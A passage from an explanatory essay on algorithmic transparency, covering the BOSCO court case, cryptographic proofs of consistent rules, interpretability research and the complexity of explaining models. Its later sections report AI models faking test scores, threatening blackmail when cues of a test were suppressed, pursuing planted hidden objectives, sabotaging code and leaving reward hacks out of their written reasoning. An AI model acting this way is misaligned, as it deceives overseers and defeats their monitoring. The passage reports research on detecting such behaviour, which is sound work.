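According to Civio (2025), the judges accepted that opening the code might create risks. But they found that the lower courts had taken the experts' general warnings at face value and hadn't weighed them against the public interest in this program. If the possibility of an attack were enough to refuse access, no citizen could obtain the code of any government program. The judges added that developers can usually foresee such risks and design for them, and that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses the developers missed. They gave the example of Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app during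 the pandemic.

The court held that intellectual property protection is weaker when the state owns a program and isn't trying to sell it, and that the government hadn't explained what harm disclosure would do. In favor of disclosure, the court considered that BOSCO made its decisions automatically and gave no reasons for them, and that a mistake in the program could deny the discount to thousands of applicants, whereas a clerk's mistake affects only one. The judges also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly. This may be the best argument for giving the code to an outside group, because confidential inspection is an alternative only if someone carries it out.

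Civio says that the ruling applies to any program that public bodies use to make decisions affecting citizens. The Tribunal Supremo more cautiously describes algorithmic transparency as a duty to give access "to a greater or lesser extent" to an algorithm's main features or its source code, and says that transparency *may* require the code. Another public body could still win if it showed a specific danger. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, considers the case a precedent for algorithmic transparency but finds nothing new in how the court balanced the interests.

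Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. It had also counted more than a thousand transparency decisions that Spanish public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including some aimed at social security and the public employment services.

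### Reasons for secrecy

Unlike BOSCO's owner, a private lender has to worry about competitors. Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font (2026) compare five court cases on algorithmic transparency and intellectual property, including BOSCO and the American case *State v. Loomis*. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a judge could consider a COMPAS score in sentencing even though the program's developer kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations, but these don't enable a judge or a defendant to check the calculation.

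The worry about security is greatest for programs connected to sensitive databases, as BOSCO was. Publication can also help people game a system, as spammers would if they could read a spam filter. The worry about gaming is less convincing for the bank's 35% rule. An applicant could hide a debt, but one who pays off debts to get below the limit has done what the bank wanted.

All these objections concern publication, and they are much weaker against a regulator that keeps what it learns confidential. For example, an official can examine a spam filter without helping spammers evade it. SCL's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* (2016), an article for technology lawyers, suggested independent regulators who could review and license such systems. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the regulator to be competent and thorough.

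### Proof without disclosure

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) argues that an organisation can reduce the need for trust by using cryptography to prove that it applied a fixed rule consistently, without revealing the rule.

The bank begins by committing itself to its rule, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope that everyone can see. It takes the rule P, adds a long random number r, and feeds both into a hash function H, which turns any text into a short string of characters:

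c = H(r, P)

The bank publishes c before it accepts any applications. Nobody can work out the rule from c, because the random number makes guessing impractical. The bank can't change the rule later either, because it would need a different rule that produces the same c, and no one knows a practical way to find one when the hash function is good.

When the bank decides application x with result y, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The bank proves that it knows some r and P for which H(r, P) = c and P(x) = y. The applicant knows x, y and c, so her computer can verify that the bank used the rule it had committed to and didn't invent a stricter one for her.

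In a later dispute, a court can order the bank to open the envelope, and will know it is seeing the original rule. This would solve one problem with black-box tests, because the bank couldn't show the supervisor one model and use another on its customers.

A consistently applied rule can still be unlawful. BOSCO could have passed such a test while refusing widows, since it applied the same mistaken rule to all of them. Such a proof also can't show that the applicant's recorded debts are correct. Kroll and colleagues recognised that someone still has to decide what the rule ought to be. They suggested that an organisation could also prove specific facts about a secret rule, such as that it ignores an applicant's sex. But a rule that ignores sex can still rely on part-time work, so the supervisor would still need to compare refusal rates for men and women.

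The method works in principle for neural networks as well as for explicit rules, with the weights in the envelope, but it takes far more computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A credit model is usually much smaller, so the computing time might be acceptable for a loan. The supervisor would then know that the bank had used the same network for everyone, but would still not know why it refuses particular applicants.

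## How well do developers understand the models they train?

Even the programmers who trained a bank's network may not know why it refuses some applicants, though a cryptographic proof can show that the bank used the same network for every applicant. The training program they wrote only describes how to search for a model, and nobody wrote the model that the search finds.

Developers choose the data, the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect) and the objective, a formula that scores the network's output. A language model's first objective is usually to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The parameters start out random. The training procedure then works out how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the error on a few examples, moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many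 times:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the error with respect to θ)

Here θ is a parameter and η sets the size of the step. Nobody chooses the final value of θ or decides what it should represent.

The training objective scores only the output, so training can settle on any internal method that lowers the error. This is how Weller's image classifier could learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training with evolution, which has simple basic principles but produces extremely intricate organisms. Training can also produce structures that nobody planned. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one that the company's researchers discovered inside its Claude models.

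### Prediction, diagnosis and control

Developers who understand a model should be able to predict how it will behave on new inputs, find the cause of a fault, and change one behaviour without affecting others.

The bank's 35% rule passes all these tests. The programmer could even raise the limit to 40% and know exactly whom this would affect.

A developer can only partly predict, explain and correct the decisions of a neural network that scores applicants. Test data show roughly how often the network will be wrong about people similar to those in the data, but not which unusual applicant will get a strange score. The developer can find out which changes to an application would reverse a refusal, but not why the network gives those facts so much weight. Retraining the network to correct one mistake may also create others.

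To do better, she has to look inside the network.

### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

Studying what each artificial neuron responds to is a poor way to understand a language model, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the mismatch between neurons and concepts a major obstacle to understanding these models.

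If one layer of a credit network has only two neurons but has to keep track of three facts, it could give each fact its own pattern of activity.

| Fact about the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 1 | 0 |
| Short time in the job | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent change of address | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer checks for a fact by multiplying each neuron's activity by the number in that fact's row and adding the results. If high debts are the only fact that applies to an applicant, the neurons' activities are 1 and 0. The check gives 1 for high debts and −0.5 for each of the other facts, and the network can treat negative results as "no". If she has also been in her job for only a short time, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the check gives about 0.5 for both facts, which is weaker but still readable. If all three facts apply, the patterns cancel out, and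 the network can't distinguish her from an applicant with none of them.

Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are relevant at once. This is usually true of language, since any given concept, such as spiders or Texas, is irrelevant to most sentences. But superposition makes the network hard to inspect. A programmer who looked only at neuron 1 would see it react to debts, employment and addresses, and might conclude that it had no clear function. To understand it, she would need the rows of the table, which training doesn't produce.

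### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those rows. Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activity x at some point inside it. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from a few items on a long list of candidate concepts, called features, by making this total small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which can't be negative. The squared difference penalises a poor copy, and the sum, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and label it. They can test the label by strengthening or weakening the feature and watching the model's output.

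In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature was clearly related to the bridge and could affect the output. The result is less impressive as a test of control, because the same change would also bring bridges into unrelated conversations.

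The autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in the activity they copied, but they missed concepts that the model evidently had. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, though the model could list them all.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more discouraging result in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team compared two ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. One used sparse autoencoder features, and the other used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity with labelled examples. The probes did better on kinds of requests that hadn't appeared in the training examples, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

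Researchers can only use a probe to look for something they have already thought of and collected examples of. An autoencoder produces a list of features without researchers specifying what to find, so it may be useful to a developer who doesn't know what is wrong. But even a good list doesn't show how the model combines those features to produce an answer.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those combinations. It begins with a "replacement model", which substitutes features for the original model's neurons. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

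The replacement is an imperfect copy. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever its activity differs from the original's, so that both produce exactly the same output. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

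Here aₛ is the activity of feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t. If "Dallas" has an activity of 3 and its connection to "Texas" has a strength of 0.5, it adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the input of "Texas". The result is a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the less important ones. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically cuts the number of points to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers group related features by hand, then suppress or strengthen some groups in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

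Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also prompted the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line, and suppressing them changed which word the line was likely to end with. The model had apparently selected possible rhymes in advance. The researchers found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

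This is good evidence of diagnosis, because the researchers identified an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, changed it, and got the result they expected. But they estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement model's accuracy was also limited. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement without corrections matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. With corrections, the replacement's outputs always match the original's for the prompt under study, but it may still compute them differently. Because the method copies the original's attention patterns,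 it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

The graphs help less with prediction. Each describes one prompt, so a developer can't use the Dallas graph to predict what the model will do when the question concerns a Canadian province. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the connections that apply across all prompts. They managed this for the addition of small numbers, but found these connections harder to interpret because many interfere with one another.

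### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

They calculated how a tiny change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer, which determines the next token. They averaged the effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The average is a grid of numbers J, called a Jacobian matrix, which they used to translate the activity h at that layer into words:

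scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Multiplying h by J converts h into the terms of the final layer, and "norm" adjusts its scale. W turns the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The researchers then read the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to lead to a word from effects specific to one text.

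The J-space consists of the activity patterns that can be built from a small number of these word patterns. Typically, about 25 word patterns are active at once in the middle layers.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked highly in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

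A broader test was less successful. It applied swaps, such as France for China, to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but some abilities depend heavily on it. Removing its strongest contents reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero. The model could still classify a text's sentiment and pick out facts from a passage about as well as before.

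That also means much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of the line length in some form, yet almost no numbers appear in the J-space unless someone asks for the length. A developer who read only the J-space while the model continued the passage would miss a calculation that affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. They also found some lists of words they couldn't interpret, and the basic method can't name concepts that need more than one token.

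Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, but Anthropic also invited outside experts to assess the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model Anthropic did not make. On some Qwen prompts, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked no better than swapping the answer itself, which makes it harder to tell whether the model took two steps.

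Nanda expects the method to be moderately useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He says that basically no existing technique reliably flags everything that matters. He adds that the method identifies the concepts a model is using but reveals little about how the model calculates them.

The J-space did expose a problem with using test results to predict behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it processed the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test,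 in which case the original result is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office. Suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways. Nanda thinks errors in the method probably matter more when researchers alter a model's activity than when they only read it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to use the J-space to control a model. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections on what it was doing, as though someone had interrupted it in the middle of a task, and tested it on tasks without interruptions. In one set, the model had to summarise the work of an agent that had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 means open admission and 1 means presenting the invention as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

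That is unusually direct evidence that the researchers know why a change in training worked. On a second set of tasks, in which the model had hidden instructions to mislead users, the training cut the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Suppressing the relevant patterns raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have come from something else. Control also requires knowing whether the training changed other behaviour, which honesty scores don't measure.

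### Searching for a hidden objective

A stricter test of diagnosis is to plant a fault and ask people who don't know about it to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that did this. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the fault, while the team that could only query the model did not.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues gave a language model invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The language model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to seek high scores, not just the specific behaviors it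 was trained on.

Four teams had three days to look for anything worrying in the model and for its cause. Three succeeded. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers from the model.

The teams with full access identified the objective behind a collection of odd behaviours, so they passed the test of diagnosis. But four teams is a very small sample, and the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The training data also contained documents that described the biases outright, and the teams knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise. Developers whose model has an accidental fault may have no such documents and no reason to suspect a fault.

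Gurnee and colleagues later applied their method to a model with a similar planted objective and found "reward" and "bias" in its J-space. In another model, which Anthropic had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately" appeared in the J-space at the start of its response to an ordinary coding request. According to Anthropic, no such words appeared in an unmodified model.

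Another example, from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, involved no planted fault. The model was asked to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space while it wrote the false figures. A developer could have found the false scores by comparing the files, but the J-space reading suggests that the model represented the edit as manipulation, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

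### Can developers rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text, known as a chain of thought, is much easier than examining millions of features. But the text is part of the model's output, so developers can't assume it describes what caused the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added two numbers, its account has little to do with the calculation visible in the attribution graph. The Dutch data protection authority had a similar worry about language models that explain their own decisions.

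In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and an accurate account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

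The researchers also trained models in environments with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A developer who relied on that reasoning to diagnose the flaw would almost always have missed it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that the problem also occurs without planted hints.

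Written reasoning may be a more reliable guide to how a model reaches its answer when the problem is harder. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get it right. The J-space experiments support this. Removing the strongest contents of the J-space harmed the model's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its working. The model was evidently using the text to calculate, so a developer who read it would see part of the real calculation.

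Developers could lose written reasoning as a source of evidence about their models. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models.

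OpenAI notes that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, and that the findings rest largely on tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. But a developer who can learn less from a model's reasoning has to rely more on other evidence, including tests that the model may recognise as tests.

Press reports also say that Astra uses a new architecture. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can follow their models' reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

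### Useful progress or permanent gaps?

There is a good case that understanding is improving in useful ways. In 2024 researchers could find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Two years later they could change an unstated step in a model's reasoning and predict the new answer more often than not, at least for simple factual questions. Newer methods may also need fewer resources. Training millions of features takes a lot of computing power, whereas Nanda reports that the J-space method seems to work well with as few as ten short prompts. And developers can fix a particular fault without understanding everything, just as the bank can explain a refusal without accounting for every parameter.

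Those who expect developers' understanding to remain partial can point to gaps in each method. Sparse autoencoders miss some concepts, attribution graphs don't explain attention, and most of a model's activity lies outside the J-space. Better tools may reduce these gaps, but developers also keep changing the models, and Astra shows that a newer model can be harder to monitor than an older one.

How much the gaps matter depends on what a developer wants to establish. To find the cause of one fault, a developer needs only one method that detects it, and can confirm the cause by changing it and checking whether the fault changes too. Ruling out a dangerous behaviour is much harder, because a method that misses some faults can find nothing wrong with an unsafe model. The evidence so far supports fair confidence that developers can diagnose a specific case, but much less that they can predict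 what a model will do. How well they can control a model is hard to judge without wider tests for side effects.

The bank's programmers would also have trouble applying this research, because nearly all of it concerns language models. With those models, researchers can use text to label features and can translate activity into words from the model's vocabulary. A network that produces only a credit score has no vocabulary, so the J-space method wouldn't work on it in its present form. The programmers could train a sparse autoencoder, but they would have to work out what each feature meant by comparing the applicants who activated it. Given this difficulty, the bank might reasonably consider whether it needs a neural network at all.

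## Why can explicit rules be understood where a trained network cannot?

A bank that doesn't need a neural network can use a model that people can read. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011, in print 2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky show why this matters with an imaginary bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, claiming racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicants' race. Yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten genuine applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

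Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm rejects black applicants and approves equally qualified white ones, even though it isn't given their race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they argue, it may be nearly impossible to find out why this happens, or even how. A model based on decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", so an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in poor areas or used to live there.

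A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of named variables, such as income and repayment, with arrows between them and a table of probabilities for each. If a decision tree includes a question about former addresses, an auditor who reads the tree will find it even if she never suspected it was there, whereas with a neural network she would have to think of testing addresses first.

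In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's comparison, the advantage of decision trees and Bayesian networks must come from the form of the finished model rather than from people having written the rules, because training can produce these models too. This advantage has limits. The auditor can see that the tree contains a question about addresses, but nobody chose that question, so nobody can tell her the reason for it. She also has to know that addresses are related to race.

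### What makes a rule easy to follow

The bank's 35% rule has four properties that make it easy to understand, and they help different people.

People gave the parts of an explicit rule their meanings, so a customer can check the figures and a supervisor can compare the rule with the law. A neural network also has named inputs and a named output, but the quantities it calculates in between have no names.

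Even in a large model made of explicit rules, a decision can depend on only a few of them. A decision tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten. In a neural network, every applicant's figures pass through the whole network. Having only a few rules to follow most helps an applicant who needs a short reason and a court that has to settle her case. It helps a supervisor less, because the supervisor is responsible for all 1,023 questions.

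The steps recorded in the program's log are the reason for its decision. The program calculates the applicant's debt share, finds that it is above 35%, and refuses the application. A letter to the applicant can report these steps without relying on a second program, such as SHAP or LIME, that could give the wrong reason. A regulator can check the letter against the log.

The record may still contain steps that made no difference to the decision. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether the applicant owns her home, then applies the same 35% debt limit either way. A refused renter's record would show that she rents, although an owner with the same debts would also be refused. Someone has to remove such details before the record can serve as a good refusal letter.

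A programmer can change one rule and work out whom the change affects. In a decision tree, a change to the last question on a path affects only the applicants who reach it, while a change to the first question can affect everyone. Knowing this mainly helps developers, but it also helps a supervisor who orders a correction and wants to know what else it will do.

### The same loan, judged by a network

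Under the 35% rule, the woman in the loan example would get her loan if she paid 840 euros a month on her debts instead of 900. A small network could judge her application as follows, where d is the share of her income that goes on debts and t is her time in the job in years:

h₁ = max(0, 4d − 0.5t)

h₂ = max(0, t − 2d)

score = 1 − h₁ + 0.3h₂

The bank refuses anyone with a score below zero. The expression max(0, …) replaces negative results with zero, as a common type of artificial neuron does. Her debt share d is 0.375 and t is 8/12, or about 0.67. So h₁ is 1.5 − 0.33 = 1.17, and h₂ is 0 because 0.67 − 0.75 is negative. Her score is 1 − 1.17 = −0.17, so the bank refuses her.

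| Monthly debt payments | Time in the job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 euros | 8 months | −0.17 | Refused |
| 840 euros | 8 months | −0.07 | Refused |
| 800 euros | 8 months | 0 | Approved |
| 900 euros | 10 months | −0.06 | Refused |
| 900 euros | 11 months | 0.01 | Approved |

She could pay 100 euros less a month, or wait three months and apply again. This is a good explanation, and anyone with a calculator can check it. We can also suggest names for the two units. The first responds to debts that are high for someone fairly new in a job, and the second to a long time in the job compared with debts. But these names are our guesses, because training doesn't name the units.

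A network of this kind gets harder to follow as it grows because its units switch on and off. While the same units stay on, the score follows a simple formula. If the woman's debts stayed at their present level, her score would follow three formulas in turn as her time in the job increased.

| Time in the job | Units above zero | Formula for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 months | h₁ | 1 − 4d + 0.5t |
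| 9 months to 3 years | h₁ and h₂ | 1 − 4.6d + 0.8t |
| More than 3 years | h₂ | 1 − 0.6d + 0.3t |

If the bank used only the formula that applies to her now, it would tell her to wait until she had been in the job for 12 months. The correct answer is 11 months, because the second unit switches on after 9 months and makes each further month count for more.

This mistake is small, but this network has only two units. A single layer of 1,000 units with the same two inputs can have up to 500,501 formulas, and with 30 inputs the maximum is more than 10⁵⁷. The programmer could still calculate the formula that applies to the woman's application, but it would have 30 coefficients and might stop being correct if anything in her application changed.

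A trained network is also harder to correct. Suppose the programmer wants to treat debts more leniently and changes the 4 in h₁ to 3.5. The highest acceptable debt share rises from 25% to 29% for someone who starts a job today, from 33% to 38% after eight months, and from 57% to 63% after two years. The programmer can work out these effects and decide whether they are acceptable when the network has two units, but with thousands of units, one changed weight could move the limit for many kinds of applicant, and nobody could list them all.

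### Three questions about a decision

A tree or a scorecard can also be very large, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computing it takes to answer questions about their decisions. It considers models that use n yes-or-no facts, so an application x is a list of n ones and zeros. The decision M(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

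One question is how many facts would have to change to reverse the decision. This is the smallest value of

d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

among all applications y for which M(y) ≠ M(x).

Another question is how few facts about an application x are enough to guarantee the decision M(x). A set S of these facts is a sufficient reason if M(z) = M(x) for every application z that agrees with x on the facts in S. The goal is to find the smallest such set.

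The last is how many applications the model would approve if some facts stayed fixed and the rest could vary. Barceló and colleagues call this counting completions.

The following invented scorecard approves anyone with at least 5 points.

| Fact | Points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments are at most 35% of income | 3 | No |
| At least a year in the job | 2 | No |
| No missed payments | 2 | Yes |
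| Owns a home | 1 | Yes |

She has 3 points, so the bank refuses her. The smallest change is one fact, since either lower debts or a longer time in the job would take her to 5 points or more. The smallest sufficient reason is her high debts together with her short time in the job, because nobody with both can get more than 3 points. Neither is enough alone. For example, a person with high debts can still reach 5 points if the other three facts are all in their favour. Only that one of the eight possible combinations of those three facts leads to approval, so the count for people with high debts is 1 of 8.

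The smallest change is most useful to an applicant who wants a loan. A sufficient reason is more useful to a supervisor, because it holds for everyone who shares the facts it names, so the supervisor can compare it with the law. Counts show how much a fact matters across many possible applicants, although some combinations of facts are more common than others among real applicants.

### How hard the questions are

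Barceló and colleagues study linear models such as the scorecard, neural networks with several layers, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. They also consider the simpler task of checking whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change? | Quick (PTIME) | Quick (PTIME) | NP-complete |
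| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Quick (PTIME) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Quick (PTIME) | Quick (PTIME) | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to approval? | Quick (PTIME) | #P-complete | #P-complete |

PTIME means that the number of steps a program needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If it grows with the cube, for example, a model twice as large takes eight times as long. For the other classes in the table, the running time of the known methods can, in the worst case, multiply with every few facts added.

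A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete question but may take extremely long to find one. For example, if someone suggests changing three facts in an application, the bank can immediately run the altered version through its network. For a coNP-complete question, a counterexample can quickly confirm that the answer is no. One approved applicant with the same five facts proves that those facts don't guarantee refusal, but to prove that they do, a program may have to try every combination of values for the other facts.

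Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network is harder still, because a program has to search through many sets of facts, each hard to check. This puts the question in the class Σ₂ᵖ. A #P-complete question asks how many solutions exist, and most computer scientists believe this is even harder. Nobody has proved that quick methods for any of these questions are impossible, but a quick method for one NP-complete question would solve all the others quickly, and decades of searching haven't produced one.

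The table fits the common view that networks are the hardest to explain. Trees and linear models each do better on one question, so the table doesn't show which of the two is easier.

Trees and diagrams do well on the smallest change because a program can work backwards from the decisions. It gives 0 to each end of the diagram where the decision would be reversed and infinity to each end where it would not. For every question u it then calculates

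m(u) = min(m(a), 1 + m(b))

where a is the next step after the applicant's actual answer and b is the next step after the opposite answer. The value at the first question is the smallest number of changes.

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for an ordinary decision tree. It has to include at least one fact about the applicant that blocks each path to approval. One fact may block several paths, and the smallest set can include facts that seem unimportant on their own, so the program may have to compare a huge number of combinations.

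With a linear model, the program can simply sort the facts by their points. To reverse a refusal it changes the missing facts worth most, and to guarantee one it fixes them. Counting is harder because many combinations can reach the same total. If the points are small whole numbers, though, a program can keep a tally:

N(i, s) = N(i − 1, s) + N(i − 1, s − wᵢ)

Here N(i, s) is the number of ways to get exactly s points from the first i facts, and wᵢ is the points for fact i. With 30 facts worth up to 100 points each, the tally has about 90,000 entries, while there are more than a billion combinations of facts. Rounding the points on a scorecard can therefore make it much easier to analyse.

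Networks are hard to analyze because they can compute any logical formula. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, 1 − a) means "not a" and max(0, a + b − 1) means "a and b". By combining such units, someone could build a network that approves only applications that solve a difficult logical puzzle. A program that could quickly find the smallest change needed to get an application approved by any network could then also solve the puzzle quickly.

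The table puts networks with a few layers in the same classes as networks with many. Using a finer measure, Barceló and colleagues conclude that finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, if an unproven assumption about the measure holds.

### How much this matters in practice

These results describe the worst case for each type of model, so they don't apply to every model of that type. The two-unit network belongs to a hard class, but a few lines of arithmetic were enough to explain it. Barceló and colleagues also accept that most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement, which their method doesn't measure. A computer can easily find the smallest change for a linear model with 500 facts, but a person may still be unable to understand the model.

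Short counterfactuals may be easy to find even for a large network. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can try every change up to a chosen size, whatever the model. With 50 yes-or-no facts, there are 20,875 ways to change up to three of them, and a bank's computer could test them all. There are about 10 billion ways to change exactly ten, but an applicant would have little use for advice to change that many.

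Guarantees are a more serious problem. A program that tried every possibility to confirm that five of the 50 facts make refusal certain would need to run the network on 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations of the other 45. Cleverer methods may be much faster on a particular network, but none is guaranteed to be faster on every network. The theory therefore gives a supervisor more reason to worry about neural networks than it gives an applicant who only wants to know how to get a loan.

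Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, are more pessimistic about counterfactuals. They define the best one as a compromise between getting close to the desired result and keeping the change to the input small. They prove that, even for a network with a single hidden layer, no quick method can always get close to the best unless all NP-complete problems have quick solutions. They suggest that developers stop looking for the best counterfactual and accept a reasonably good one, which existing methods often find. Their proof covers yes-or-no inputs, and they say much less is known about quantities such as income.

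A reasonably good counterfactual might be enough for the woman, as long as it is true, but it could cost her money. If the bank told her to cut her payments by 200 euros when 100 would do, she would get the loan but pay off more debt than necessary.

### Rules can be hard to analyse too

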